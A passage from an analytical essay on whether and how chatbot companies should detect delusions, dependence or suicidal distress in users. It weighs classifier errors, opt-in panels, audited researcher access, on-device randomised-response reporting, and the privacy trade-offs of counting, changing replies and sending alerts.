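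The list of exclusions does not mention religion. Most readers would not call a Christian deluded for believing in miracles, even though miracles are physically impossible by definition. Members of small or new faiths are at greater risk of being labeled deluded because fewer people share their beliefs. It is unclear how often classifiers mistake religious messages for delusions.

Anthropic has found many false alarms in classifiers that look for rule-breaking. The classifiers flagged job applicants asking for help with a CV, programmers with questions about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players describing a monster's combat statistics. They also missed real violations, flagging only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues found these errors by grouping conversations and comparing the classifiers' flags with a second model's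 ratings. A company could check a delusion classifier in the same way before letting it affect anyone's account.

Mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Hobbs and colleagues cite earlier research that found automated moderation disproportionately flags language about LGBTQ+ people. A delusion classifier with the same fault could lead a reviewer to read someone's messages only because that person had described their identity.

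A false alarm can also cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Companion users already hear "psychotic" as an insult, and an official-looking warning could convince them that even the chatbot's maker thinks they are mad. Closing an account would take away a companion that some users fear losing more than they fear losing their privacy. Even when the label is correct, abruptly cutting off a dependent user may leave them with nobody to talk to.

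### Ways to measure harm while revealing less

Three other designs would give researchers some of what they need.

| Design | What others see | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in panel | Whatever participants agree to share | Changes over months, including life outside the chat | People who decline |
| Audited access for outside researchers | Totals and group summaries | Rates among a company's users | Rare groups and individual histories |
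| Analysis on the user's device | A deliberately unreliable yes or no | Rates among very large numbers of users | Errors that only someone reading the chats could find |

Anthropic runs something close to an opt-in panel. It interviews Claude users, may combine their answers with grouped summaries of their usage, and can compare the responses of people who take part more than once. A panel is the only design in the table that could show whether a user had stopped seeing friends. But people who donate chat logs already differ from other users, and those who are ashamed or suspicious would be the least likely to join a panel.

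Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the best example of outside access, a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions for Clio to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, without seeing any of the conversations themselves. Anthropic could object to their reports only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality and accuracy, so the teams were free to publish unwelcome findings. However, Anthropic first removed or edited some results, affecting between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study.

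None of the three teams tried to measure delusions or dependence, and the pilot suggests that doing so would be hard. The teams tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some of the questions then gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one Oxford question because it suspected the wording was at fault. The researchers could not read the chats, so they could not have found such errors on their own. In a study of delusions, clinicians could check flagged conversations only from users who consented, but the classifier might be wrong most often about those who refused.

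A classifier could instead run on the user's phone and send back only its answer. The phone could protect the user further by adding noise, as randomised-response surveys do. If it reported the classifier's answer 70% of the time and the opposite 30% of the time, a "yes" would be about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as likely from a flagged user as from an unflagged one, so it would reveal little about any one person.

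An ordinary survey has too few respondents for this method to measure a rare harm, but a large chatbot company has enough users. If the classifier flags 0.07% of users, reports from 100 million phones would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.09%. With 10 million phones, the interval would run from zero to about 0.14%. These intervals account for the noise but not for the classifier's false alarms.

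Following people over time would weaken the protection. If each phone sent a fresh answer every week and the user's state did not change, the factor of 2.3 could grow to about 4,800 after ten weeks. Users would also gain little privacy from the company, because most chatbots run on company servers and the company receives the text anyway. Keeping the text from the company requires running the whole chatbot on the device, which some of the Reddit users wanted. Nobody could then count those users' cases or send them help unless they agreed to share something.

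### Whether companies should look

The argument for detection is that it can reach people whom no other method does. Someone who no longer recognizes that they are unwell won't complain, and if they live alone, no relative will do it for them. A suicidal user may have told only the chatbot. The company already stores these messages and scans them for other purposes. If it declined to look for distress, the messages would be no more private, and the company would be ignoring evidence that someone's life was in danger.

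Opponents can reply that people speak freely to a chatbot because they expect nobody else to read the conversation. If a company breaks this expectation, users may stop disclosing what it needs to know, and may lose the only place where they felt able to talk. The company's reviewers are not the user's doctors, and the user never asked to be assessed. Reviewers could mistakenly send police to a novelist's home or reveal to a hostile parent that a child is gay. A system that can find suicidal users could also find users who are planning a protest, and Tamkin and colleagues list misuse against civil liberties among Clio's risks.

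These objections are much weaker against counting, provided that the company deletes the labels and lets outsiders test its privacy protections. Changing the reply is also easier to defend, because nobody else learns anything and a mistake usually does little harm. Alerts need a stronger justification. Trusted contacts partly meet the objections, since an adult chooses the contact in advance, while well enough to decide. But they don't protect a person who has nobody to nominate, and an adult who becomes deluded may withdraw the nomination before an alert is needed. Before extending alerts to delusions or dependence, a company should at least publish how many it already sends, how many prove mistaken, and whether the people involved were better off afterwards.
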